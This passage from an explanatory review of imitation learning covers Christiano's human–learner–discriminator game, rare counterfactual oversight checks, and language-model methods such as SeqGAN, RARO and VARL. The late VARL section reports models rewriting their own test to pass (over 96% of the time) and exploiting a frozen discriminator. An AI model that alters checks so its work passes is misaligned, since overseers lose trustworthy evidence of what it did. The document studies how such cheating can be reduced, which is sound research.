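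At the end, the developer can inspect the policies and choose one, or have the learner pick among several at random, with probabilities that make the mixture's feature expectations match the demonstrator's. The weights from step 2 may not be the demonstrator's real ones.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also proved that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the following number of demonstrations is enough:

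$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For single-step explanations with 10 features, a permitted loss of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 12,000. The number needed in practice can be much lower than this worst case. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds for each style, the researchers chose a policy by inspection, and every chosen policy resembled its demonstration. The careful learner spent 60% of its time in the right-hand lane, as the demonstrator had, and hardly ever hit another car. The nasty learner was colliding 13% of the time, compared with 12% for the demonstrator.

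### Conservative and liberal copying

In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano distinguishes two versions of this approach. A liberal learner tries to work out the demonstrator's actual goals and pursues them, even by quite different means. A conservative learner aims to do at least as well as the demonstrator according to every preference in some large class.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give a formula that expresses the conservative aim. They use costs in place of rewards, so lower is better, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the class of cost functions under consideration:

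$$\min_{\pi} \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c]$$

For each policy, the inner part finds the cost function on which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator. The outer part then picks the policy that does best in this worst case. If the result is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator on every cost function in the class.

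Often the learner can achieve this only by imitating closely. Suppose the class includes one cost function that penalises long explanations and another that penalises short ones. The learner then has to match the doctor's average length, because any departure from it would do worse on one of the two. The same applies to every feature that the class can both reward and penalise. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano says that Abbeel and Ng's method can never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that a linear function of the features can measure. For example, if the doctor always apologises before giving the figures and one of the features records apologies, the learner will apologise too.

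A liberal learner has more freedom. If it inferred that the doctor wanted the patient to feel calm, it might write something soothing that left out the false alarms. Christiano prefers the conservative version because he does not trust inferred goals as a basis for judging behaviour very different from the expert's. He also mentions compromises, such as considering many models of the expert's preferences and limitations, then guaranteeing good average performance under each one.

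The conservative version has a serious problem with learners that cannot imitate the demonstrator closely. It does not let them reach the same goal in another way, so the demonstrator has to work in a way they can imitate.

### Training a learner against a discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the other method that Christiano builds on, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They worked with images, but the mathematics is the same for text.

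Let $p$ be the demonstrator's distribution over explanations and $q$ the learner's, and let $D(y)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the demonstrator wrote $y$. The objective is

$$\min_{q} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log(1 - D(y))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the learner to lower it. Each explanation $y$ contributes $p(y) \log D(y) + q(y) \log(1 - D(y))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives the best possible discriminator for a given learner:

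$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + q(y)}$$

Suppose the doctor includes a story about a patient in 90% of explanations, the learner does so in only 10%, and the discriminator can detect no other difference. The discriminator should then assign a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, that the doctor wrote a text with a story, and 10% that the doctor wrote a text without one.

With this discriminator, the objective equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$. It is lowest when the two distributions are identical, and the discriminator then gives every text a probability of one half. A learner that can match the demonstrator exactly should therefore do so. But the block-stacking robot cannot match its demonstrator exactly, and it got its best Jensen–Shannon score by always failing, so a discriminator alone does not solve its problem.

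Ho and Ermon combined the two methods by training a policy against a discriminator that compares situations and actions. This avoids choosing a short list of features by hand. It also deals better with the small mistakes that build up under behavioural cloning, because the comparison covers everything the learner does in an attempt. On simulated physical control tasks, their method did much better than competing methods.

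### One round with Hugh, Arthur and Eva

Christiano's game has three players: Hugh, the human demonstrator; Arthur, the learner; and Eva, another AI system that acts as the discriminator. Hugh always does the task, and within that limit he tries to make Eva mistake his work for Arthur's. Arthur has no information about what the task is for, and its only aim is to make Eva mistake its output for Hugh's.

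In a round about the medical test, Hugh and Arthur each write an explanation. Eva reads both and guesses which is Hugh's. If the guess is right, Eva gains 1 point and Arthur loses 1, and if it is wrong, the reverse happens. Christiano assigns no payoff to Hugh, who is in effect on Arthur's side. If Eva is right with probability $a$, its average payoff is $2a - 1$, which is zero when it does no better than chance.

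Suppose Hugh starts by writing as he normally would, and 90% of his explanations include a story about one of his patients. Arthur can produce a convincing story only 10% of the time. Eva learns that a personal story signals a human author and identifies Hugh 90% of the time, so Eva averages 0.8 points a round and Arthur −0.8. Training pushes Arthur towards writing more stories. Arthur may fill its texts with unconvincing ones and never explain the false alarms.

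Hugh notices from Eva's guesses that his stories give him away. Stories are not essential to the explanation, so he replaces them with a count of people out of 1,000, which Arthur can also write. Once Eva has retrained, stories no longer help, and Arthur gains most by writing a count that resembles Hugh's. Eva may then find another clue, such as Hugh's habit of addressing the reader by name, and Hugh will have to drop that too. If Eva runs out of clues, it is right half the time and both payoffs average zero. Arthur's texts now explain the test result, though nobody has written down what a good explanation is.

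Christiano uses a video game to make the same point in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The discriminator may then learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. A learner trained to be classified as human may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Christiano recommends that the human find out what the discriminator has learned, stop collecting stars and keep trying to maximise the score. The discriminator then trains again, and the process repeats.

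Sometimes the human cannot easily avoid looking human. For instance, the human's path through the game world might be shaped differently from the AI's. Christiano suggests that the human could steer an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", so that the path looks like a machine's.

### When the learner can succeed

Christiano says the game can teach Arthur whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do. This may be less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection cannot move at all.

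More exactly, the intersection of Hugh and Arthur, relative to Eva, can achieve a task $X$ if Eva cannot learn to divide the ways of achieving $X$ into two sets, $H$ and $A$, such that both of the following hold:

- $A$ contains nothing that Hugh can learn to do.
- $H$ contains nothing that Arthur can learn to do.

To derive the condition, suppose that training has failed, meaning that the players have stopped improving and Arthur still does not achieve $X$. Hugh always achieves it, and Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so Eva can tell Arthur from Hugh. Eva's classifier also attributes every successful way of doing the task to either Hugh or Arthur, including ways that neither is using. Let $H$ be the successes attributed to Hugh and $A$ those attributed to Arthur.

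Arthur has stopped improving, so it cannot learn to produce anything in $H$, since doing so would fool Eva and raise its payoff. Hugh cannot learn to produce anything in $A$ either, because he is trying to do the task while looking like Arthur, and producing something in $A$ would achieve both. So if training fails, Eva has learned a division that keeps Arthur out of $H$ and Hugh out of $A$. Training therefore succeeds if Eva cannot learn such a division.

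Suppose there are only three good ways to explain the test result:

| Way of explaining | Hugh can do it | Arthur can do it |
|---|---|---|
| A story about a real patient | Yes | No |
| A count of 1,000 people | Yes | Yes |
| A tally of 100,000 simulated patients | No | Yes |

Eva has to attribute the count to either Hugh or Arthur. If she puts it in $H$, Arthur can use it to pass for Hugh, and if she puts it in $A$, Hugh can use it to pass for Arthur. However she divides $H$ from $A$, one of them can pass for the other, so the intersection can explain the result. Without the count, Eva could put the story in $H$ and the tally in $A$, and training would fail. Arthur might still write a tally, but the game would give him no reason to, since Eva would catch a good tally as easily as a bad explanation.

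The condition depends on Eva because a more discerning Eva can distinguish more ways of succeeding. Hugh's and Arthur's counts might differ in sentence rhythm in a way that neither can change. If Eva learns to detect this difference, there are in effect two kinds of count, and the division that shuts out both players returns, even though a patient would find both texts equally clear. Eva therefore has to be good enough to recognise success, but not so good that it can always identify the author. Christiano mentions evidence from adversarial networks that the learner and the discriminator need to be roughly equal in ability.

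He considers the condition close to the best anyone could hope for. If the intersection cannot do a task, it seems natural to say that Arthur cannot do it in a human-like way. That is reasonable when Hugh and Arthur succeed by really different methods, but less so when only a trivial difference in rhythm separates them.

### Who decides what counts as success

The scheme has no formal success criterion, but it relies on two informal ones. Hugh has to know when he has done the task, and Eva has to learn to tell success from failure.

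Nothing in the game checks whether Hugh does the task well. If one of the gynaecologists who got Gigerenzer's screening question wrong played Hugh, Arthur would learn to explain the wrong answer. Hugh's incentives could also lead him to lower his standards, because a slightly worse explanation may look more like Arthur's. Christiano stipulates that Hugh always does the task, which rules this out in theory. In practice, Hugh would have to keep to his own standard of clarity while trying to imitate a machine that has not reached it.

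Eva's part is harder. Suppose Hugh writes that 9 of the 98 people with positive results are ill, and Arthur, explaining a test for another disease, divides by the wrong total. If Eva responds only to style, Arthur passes for Hugh despite the mistake. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano says that the learner's behaviour will be roughly as good as the expert's for every notion of "good" at once, but only if the classifier can learn to distinguish different levels of goodness.

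In work on apprenticeship learning, Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward includes something that the features leave out, the learner's loss grows at most in proportion to the largest value of the omitted part. The loss is small if the omission is minor. But in an explanation of a medical test, correct arithmetic is a large part of what matters, so a discriminator that ignores it provides little protection. Ho and Ermon add that if no cost function in the class explains the expert's behaviour well, a learner that does better than the expert on all of them may still behave differently.

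A discriminator that can detect anything would not solve this, because a finite set of demonstrations contains only a tiny fraction of the good explanations that Hugh could write. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching would forbid the learner from doing anything that is missing from the sample. Eva therefore has to generalise from Hugh's texts to others like them, and what Arthur learns depends on which texts Eva treats as alike.

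It also matters how much of the work Eva sees. A classifier might easily tell a won board game from a lost one but not a good single move from a bad one, because the effect of one move on the result is complicated. Similarly, it might be able to judge a whole explanation but not its first sentence. Christiano suggests that the demonstrator and the learner could give a reason for each step, so that the classifier has more to judge.

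If Eva can check facts, however, the game can deal with a problem that likelihood training leaves open, where the learner copies the doctor's confidence without the doctor's knowledge. Eva would learn that accurate figures for rare diseases come from Hugh. Hugh could then stop giving the figure from memory and instead tell the patient to ask for it and explain how to use it, which Arthur can do honestly too.

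### Discovering what gives the demonstrator away

Hugh can adapt only if he understands what Eva has learned. Christiano suggests that he might learn this by trial and error from detailed feedback, by inspecting how the discriminator works, or by having it explain its judgements. Inspection is easy in Abbeel and Ng's system because the classifier is a short list of weights. For the careful driving style, the weight for collisions was −0.077 and the weight for the right-hand lane was +0.032. A neural network that classifies written explanations has no such list, and it may identify Hugh from a pattern across hundreds of words.

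Much of this adaptation already happens without a formal game. Christiano remarks that researchers tend to choose tasks their systems can do and to demonstrate them in ways the systems can copy. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe a clear case from a contest in which they came second of 16 teams. Simulated robot arms did delicate jobs, such as fitting a letter-shaped peg into a slot with 4 millimetres of clearance. The team's demonstrator was a program with full access to the simulator, while the learner had no memory and saw only a camera image, its joint positions and a code for the instruction.

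The program almost always succeeded, but it was a bad teacher. Once a peg was in place, it held still for 10 to 15 steps before opening the gripper. These steps all looked the same on camera, so the learner learned to hold still and never let go. One version failed all 240 trials, usually by gripping a correctly placed peg until time ran out. The team therefore changed the teacher. They called a teacher imitable if it takes the same action in any two situations the learner cannot tell apart, and if its methods leave enough room for the learner's errors. After they shortened the pauses and made other changes, the learner succeeded in 61 of 80 trials, up from 34, despite training on 6% fewer examples. The official score for the peg task eventually rose from 0.44 to 0.88.

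The team introduced several changes at once, so it's unclear how much each one contributed, and they found every problem by studying failures by hand. Hugh would have to do the same with Eva's guesses. Studying a robot arm's failures this way took experts, even though a stall is easy to see.

### A teacher that adapts automatically

A better-informed teacher can be a worse one. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls this the imitation gap and offers it as one explanation for the finding that imitating "more intelligent" teachers can lead to worse policies. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, tried to close the gap by training the teacher to meet the student halfway. Their teacher is a policy $\pi_T$ that learns by reinforcement, with a penalty for acting in ways that the student's policy $\pi_S$ does not reproduce:

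$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right]$$

The reward $r$ keeps the teacher doing the task, as Hugh must, and the KL penalty replaces Eva in pushing the teacher to be easy to imitate. A third network predicts what the student would do in each situation, so the teacher has a running estimate of the student's abilities.

The researchers first tested the method on a maze with lava in it. The teacher could tell lava from safe path, but the two looked the same to the student. An ordinary teacher went through the maze and picked up extra reward along the way, but its students could not imitate it. The adapted teacher gave up that reward and walked around the outside, and its student reached the goal in every test.

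The other tasks were flying a small drone between pillars and opening a drawer with a robot arm, both guided by camera. The table shows how often the students succeeded.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | DAgger | Joint training, teacher does not adapt | Joint training, teacher adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 5% | 8% | 38% | 46% |
| Drawer | 16% | 34% | 61% | 88% |

The teachers succeeded at least 98% of the time, whether they adapted or not. With adaptation, the drone teacher learned to point its camera in the direction of flight, and some of the drawer teachers learned to keep the arm from hiding the handle, although nobody had specified either behavior. The drawer result is fairly convincing, but for the drone, adaptation added only 8 percentage points over three training runs, no more than the variation between runs. Most of the improvement over cloning came from a part of the network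 that the teacher and student shared.

These experiments support half of Christiano's idea. A learner can do much better when its demonstrator gives up some convenience to be imitable. But the teachers in both robot projects could adapt without getting worse at the task because it had a formal test of success. Explanations have no such test, so only Hugh's judgement could keep them from getting worse.

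*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to text. It trains a single language model as both teacher and student, and gives extra information only to the teacher. The two improve together, and the student learns to do without the extra information. This method also relies on a reward to show which of the teacher's attempts are worth copying.

### Whether the game settles down

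The derivation of the intersection condition assumes that the players reach a point where none of them can improve. Simple training methods may never reach that point. Suppose Hugh writes explanations of about 150 words and Arthur writes 50. Eva learns that short texts are Arthur's, so Arthur switches to 400 words. If Eva now trains only on Arthur's latest texts, it learns that long ones are Arthur's. Arthur can then go back to 50, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

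Abbeel and Ng's algorithm prevents this, because each new classifier has to separate the demonstrator from every policy found so far. If Eva were trained on both the short and the long texts, she would reject both, and Arthur would have to write about 150 words. Christiano recommends the same approach in general. He says Eva should train against all of Arthur's past strategies, weighted equally, and be rewarded for being less predictable.

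The theory offers weaker guarantees for neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the learner's distribution converges to the demonstrator's if the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and the learner's distribution can change freely by small amounts. Real training meets neither requirement. It alternates between partial updates of two networks, and if the learner gets too far ahead of the discriminator, it may produce nearly the same output every time. Arthur would then send every patient the same explanation, whatever their test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a theorem about the ideal objective does not show that practical alternating training is stable.

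The game may have no equilibrium. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that one exists if the learner can match the data exactly, but there is no such guarantee in other cases, and Christiano's proposal is meant for learners that cannot match people exactly. Hugh's cooperation may help, since each concession he makes brings the target closer to something Arthur can match, but it would take experiments to find out whether it helps enough.

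Christiano also observes that in a game between two opposing sides, which side moves first often does not affect the outcome, provided the players can mix their strategies. Eva could therefore fix its classifier before Hugh writes anything. Hugh would then have less work, needing to study only that classifier and not everything Eva might learn later. Eva would have to be good enough to anticipate how Hugh will approach the task. Very capable players might not need repeated rounds at all.

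### Replacing constant supervision with rare checks

Playing the game takes a lot of human work. Hugh has to study Eva, write an explanation and revise it. If the AI systems do not generalise well, he has to start again for each new subject. Christiano's solution is to play the game only rarely once Arthur is in use.

Normally Arthur's explanation goes straight to the patient. Occasionally the system holds one back, either at random or because another AI system suspects an error, and calls in Hugh. He gets time to understand the patient's question but does not see Arthur's explanation, because he could fool Eva by copying it. Eva has not seen it either, and Hugh can ask Eva questions to learn how it is likely to judge. He then writes an explanation that he wants the patient to read and that is likely to pass for Arthur's. Eva reads both explanations and guesses who wrote each, and the usual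 payoffs follow. Arthur is trained to write every explanation as if it were about to be checked.

*Human in counterfactual loop*, another of Christiano's posts, gives 0.001% as an example of how often a system might consult a person. At that rate, a million explanations would lead to about ten checks, and Hugh could spend hours on each. Christiano gives two reasons for not reducing the rate to zero: people who are never consulted forget how to do the job, and the learner needs examples. A system with a good general understanding of people might need very few checks. A weak one would need them often, but many copies of the system could share the results.

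The checks have to be unpredictable. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares them to the common practice of labelling a random sample of the cases a system meets in use. A later post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, makes the same connection in its title. The decision to check comes after the learner has produced its answer, so the checked cases cannot differ systematically from the unchecked ones. A learner that does well on the checked cases must on average do equally well on the rest. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because patients' questions may change after the developers have collected their examples.

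The guarantee concerns averages, however, so rare errors can still occur. If one explanation in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, a million explanations include about 100 such errors, but the chance that ten random checks will find even one is about 0.1%. The second trigger, the AI system that looks for likely errors, is therefore important because it can direct Hugh to the suspicious cases. It can do this only if it can recognise a bad explanation, an ability the scheme already requires of Eva.

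## Language models trained to fool a judge of authorship

Christiano's game has three players, but most of the training involves only two, a learner and a discriminator. This adversarial training began with images. It proved much harder with text, and for several years it gave worse results than simply predicting demonstrations. Researchers who start from large language models have recently done much better, including on poems and stories.

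### Why words made it difficult

An image generator can improve in tiny steps. If a slightly darker pixel would make a picture look more real to the discriminator, training can adjust the generator to darken that pixel a little. Text can't be adjusted this way, because there is no word 1% of the way from "about" to "roughly". *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a second difficulty. Its discriminator judged only finished texts, so the score for a bad explanation did not show which word had spoiled it.

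SeqGAN deals with both problems by treating writing as reinforcement learning. The reward is the discriminator's estimate $D(y)$ of the probability that a text is real. To score an unfinished text, the learner completes it $N$ times at random and averages the results:

$$Q(y_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(y^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $y_{1:t}$ is the text so far and $y^{(n)}$ is the $n$th completed version. Suppose the learner is explaining the medical test and has written "Of 1,000 people, 10". If completed versions of this text score 0.6 on average, while those that begin "Of 1,000 people, 100" score 0.2, training makes "10" more likely after "Of 1,000 people,".

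Yu and colleagues trained a small network, SeqGAN, this way on 16,394 Chinese quatrains of 20 characters each. They then mixed 20 real poems with 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from a network trained only by likelihood, and asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry which ones a person had written. The experts attributed 60% of the real poems to a person, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the other network's. This is a good result for SeqGAN, although the experts' doubts about the real poems suggest that 20 characters gave them little evidence of who wrote a poem.

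Training was also unstable. When the researchers updated the learner many times for each discriminator update, the learner improved so quickly that the discriminator's scores became misleading. Training was stable only when they retrained the discriminator before the learner could fool it.

The poetry test could not detect another weakness, a lack of variety. The experts judged each poem separately, so a network that wrote one excellent poem 20 times would have done very well. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) argued in *Language GANs Falling Short* that many apparent successes of adversarial training for text came from a loss of variety. They showed that a much simpler method could trade variety for quality more effectively.

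The method is to lower the temperature, a setting $\alpha$ that controls how strongly a language model favours its most likely tokens. The model raises each token's probability $p_i$ to the power $1/\alpha$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\alpha}}$$

Suppose the first token of an explanation determines whether the model counts people, uses Bayes' rule or compares the test to a smoke alarm, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 66%, 24% and 11%. At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always counts people.

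Caccia and colleagues first used an artificial benchmark that measures only quality, where lower scores are better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best adversarial system scored 6.91. A network trained by likelihood scored 9.40 at the normal temperature but 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4. On real news text, they also measured variety, and the likelihood-trained model had better quality than the adversarial ones at every level of variety.

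They also found that the variety of a learner's output fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Most of the published programs they tried tended to write nearly the same thing every time. Their own adversarial learners did best when they had long likelihood training first and changed very little afterwards. Caccia and colleagues concluded that the difficulties of adversarial training did more harm than exposure bias, the build-up of mistakes when a learner continues its own text. Supporters of adversarial training had hoped it would cure that bias. A later system, described in *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), narrowed the gap with likelihood training but did not clearly overtake it.

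### What large language models changed

The recent systems keep SeqGAN's main idea of using the discriminator's score as a reward, but they start with much more capable models. SeqGAN's learner learned only from the poems in its training set, and its discriminator was a small network that detected local patterns. In the recent systems, both usually start as copies of a language model that can already follow instructions, so the learner writes fluently before adversarial training begins and the discriminator's score can depend on what a text means.

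A simple example is generative adversarial distillation, which Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used to train small models to write like GPT-5-Chat. The demonstrator is therefore another model. The discriminator gives each answer a score $D$, and training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

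where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the teacher's answer scores well above the student's. The student's reward is its own score.

GPT-4o, as judge, gave the largest student an average score of 52.1, compared with 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers and 51.7 for the teacher. These differences are small, but human annotators also preferred the adversarially trained students. In almost every comparison with the original or fine-tuned model, the students won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

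Chi and colleagues also tried training the discriminator first and then freezing it. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit the frozen discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, much longer than the teacher's. They saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training. The discriminator also needed a period of training beforehand. A mid-sized student scored 50.8 with this earlier training but 49.0 without it, which was slightly worse than with fine-tuning.

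### One model as writer and critic

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use expert answers to teach a model to reason before it answers. The experts' answers contain no reasoning to copy, so the model has to discover for itself what kind of thinking leads to answers like theirs. The method is called RARO, for Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization. A single language model plays both the writer and the critic, which is their name for the discriminator. Each round of training has five steps:

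1. The program picks questions from the collection, each with an expert's answer.
2. As the writer, the model reasons about each question and produces 16 answers.
3. As the critic, the model receives the question, the expert's answer and one of the writer's answers. It reasons about the two answers, then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.
4. The program stores the new pairs of answers. It then trains the critic on a mixture, half from the current round and half from all earlier rounds.
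5. A single reinforcement learning update changes the model in both roles.

The rewards are

$$R_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{picks the expert's answer}] + \tau_{\text{critic}} \, \mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

$$R_{\text{writer}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{picks the writer's answer}] + \tau_{\text{writer}} \, \mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the researchers set $\tau_{\text{critic}}$ to 0.55 and $\tau_{\text{writer}}$ to 0.6.

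The option to declare a tie matters most once the writer has become good. Suppose the critic finds a doctor's explanation of the medical test and the model's equally convincing. If it had to choose, it would guess, and the writer would get 1 or 0 at random, so training would reward some explanations and discourage others for no reason. With a tie, the writer always gets 0.6. The critic does better by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure of its choice, because a guess would then score less on average than the 0.55 it gets for a tie.

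The researchers tested RARO on two kinds of math problem and on poetry. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. With 19, 11, 48 and 6, for instance, one solution is 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). GPT-5 wrote the expert answers for this task. The other problems came from DeepMath, a large collection of harder problems. A verifier exists for both kinds of math problem, but the researchers used it only to measure the results. For poetry, the expert answers were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a short request for each one.

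| Task (model size) | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (7 billion) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert's poem (7 billion) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, RARO performed nearly as well as training with a verifier. The model learned to try combinations, check whether a result was too high or too low, and try again. Its accuracy rose to 61.3% when it could reason at twice the length allowed in training, while extra length made no difference to the fine-tuned model. However, RARO needs more steps than training with a verifier, and each step took 15% to 32% longer.

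Most tasks in this field are more like poetry, where the evidence is weaker. GPT-5 was the only judge, and it still chose the experts' poems over the model's three times out of four. But RARO did not use GPT-5's verdicts as a reward, so the model had no direct incentive to write for GPT-5's taste. Training was also less steady than on mathematics, and the rewards of both writer and critic swung up and down.

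Fine-tuning worked poorly for Cai and colleagues, but in a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, expert readers preferred passages from fine-tuned models to those of human writers. Differences in setup may explain this. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model on one author at a time and told it what each passage should contain, while Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on poems by many authors and gave it a short request.

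### What each part of RARO contributes

Cai and colleagues removed one part of RARO at a time and retrained a small model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for writer and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason first | 35.9% |
| No stored answers from earlier rounds | 35.4% |
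| Fine-tuning, for comparison | 35.7% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the evidence that ties or a shared model help is weak. The evidence for the other parts is stronger, partly because the researchers could see what went wrong during training. Without reasoning, for example, the critic called every pair a tie, so every answer earned the same 0.6 and the writer had nothing to learn from.

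Without the stored answers, the writer alternated between a few tricks, each of which worked again once the critic had lost the ability to catch it. After about 300 steps the critic's reward began to swing wildly, and eventually it too output only ties. Christiano had recommended training the discriminator against all the learner's past strategies to prevent this kind of cycle.

The critic can also help after training. The model writes 16 answers, and the critic compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one is left. On DeepMath this raised the largest model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%, so the critic had learned something about which answers are correct. On poetry the same procedure left the win rate at 25.0%. The critic may have learned to recognise features of published poems without learning which of the model's own poems were better, though its preferences may also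 have been sound but different from GPT-5's.

### Combining a discriminator with a test

Some tasks have a test that covers only part of what people want. A program can check whether a bug fix works, for example, but not whether a colleague would find it easy to follow. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine such a test with a discriminator trained on human work. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies the two:

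$$R(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the test}] \times D(\phi(y), x)$$

$D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person produced the output, and $\phi$ is a function that selects the discriminator's input. A bug fix that fails the test gets a reward of 0. One that passes gets 0.8 if the discriminator estimates an 80% chance that a person wrote it, and 0.1 if the estimate is 10%.

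The researchers considered other ways to convert the discriminator's estimate into a reward. One common choice is the logarithm of the odds, $\log \frac{D}{1-D}$, but it is negative whenever the discriminator rates a machine as the more likely author. A learner whose work did not yet look human would lose reward by passing the test. The plain probability, $D$, avoids this problem because it always lies between 0 and 1, which also keeps training steadier.

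The bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a fix written by a person. VARL raised the share of bugs the model fixed from 50% to 65% while keeping its changes about as small as people's. Training on the test alone reached similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program despite instructions not to. Fine-tuning produced small changes that often did not work.

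Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the discriminator's score alone, the closest of these experiments to Christiano's game. The model's changes stayed small, but its accuracy did not improve. Christiano's argument assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, but this discriminator had learned what a human fix looks like and apparently could not tell whether a fix worked. RARO's critic did much better on Countdown, perhaps because it reasons before it judges and can compare the answer with the expert's, and because Countdown answers are easy to check.

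### Stories that are mostly ominous

The second task was to write stories in response to prompts from Reddit, with 25,000 highly rated human stories as demonstrations. No verifier exists for this task, so a language model judged the stories. During training, a story passed if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose it over the human story for the same prompt. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, made the final comparisons with different instructions.

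VARL raised the share of wins against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone gave slightly more wins but made the stories much more alike. More than half of these stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, which almost never happened with the other methods. Fine-tuning reduced the number of wins because the model's stories tended to become incoherent and repetitive.

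A discriminator can counteract this sameness because it compares the learner's whole output with people's. Suppose 50% of the learner's stories and 10% of the demonstrators' are ominous, and nothing else distinguishes them. The ideal discriminator then gives an ominous story a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, of being written by a human, and any other story 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. The learner's reward for a winning story is therefore almost four times as large if the story isn't ominous. This advantage shrinks as the learner's share of ominous stories falls toward 10%, where it disappears. In contrast, the outputs of early text GANs lost variety as soon as adversarial training began.

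Both judges were language models, so the win rates may partly reflect biases they share. GPT-5.5 also classified the stories by tone and style. Bias is less likely to explain the change in tone, because GPT-5.5 applied the same labels to human and machine stories.

### A test that the learner can rewrite

The third task was a flawed version of Countdown. The learner has to return two files, its solution and the test that checks it, so it can pass by changing the test. The researchers measured cheating by also running each solution against the original test. The demonstrations came from another model, o4-mini, which cheated in 10% of them.

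When trained on the flawed test alone, the model soon learned to change the test instead of doing the arithmetic. A KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model did not prevent this. The model cheated more than 96% of the time with no penalty and at both penalty strengths tested. With VARL it cheated 1% of the time, and its real accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as after training on a test it could not change.

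Damani and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty failed because it works token by token. A cheating answer can consist almost entirely of tokens that the fine-tuned model would also have written, so the penalty is small. The discriminator, by contrast, judges the whole answer. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 of VARL's training, then fell to almost nothing, presumably because the discriminator had learned to treat it as a sign of machine-written text.

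Multiplying the two parts of the reward was important here. Suppose a cheating answer scores 1 on one part, and the discriminator gives it a 1% chance of coming from the demonstrator. Adding the parts would give a reward of 1.01, while multiplying them gives only 0.01. In the experiments, adding worked about as well as multiplying for bug fixing but much worse on this task.

The result depends on the demonstrators seldom cheating. By the arithmetic in the ominous stories example, an ideal discriminator would stop discouraging cheating once the learner cheated in 10% of its answers, as the demonstrators did. The learner actually cheated in only 1%, so something in the training that the formula leaves out must have helped. The researchers warn that the method will not always prevent cheating.

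### What a discriminator latches on to

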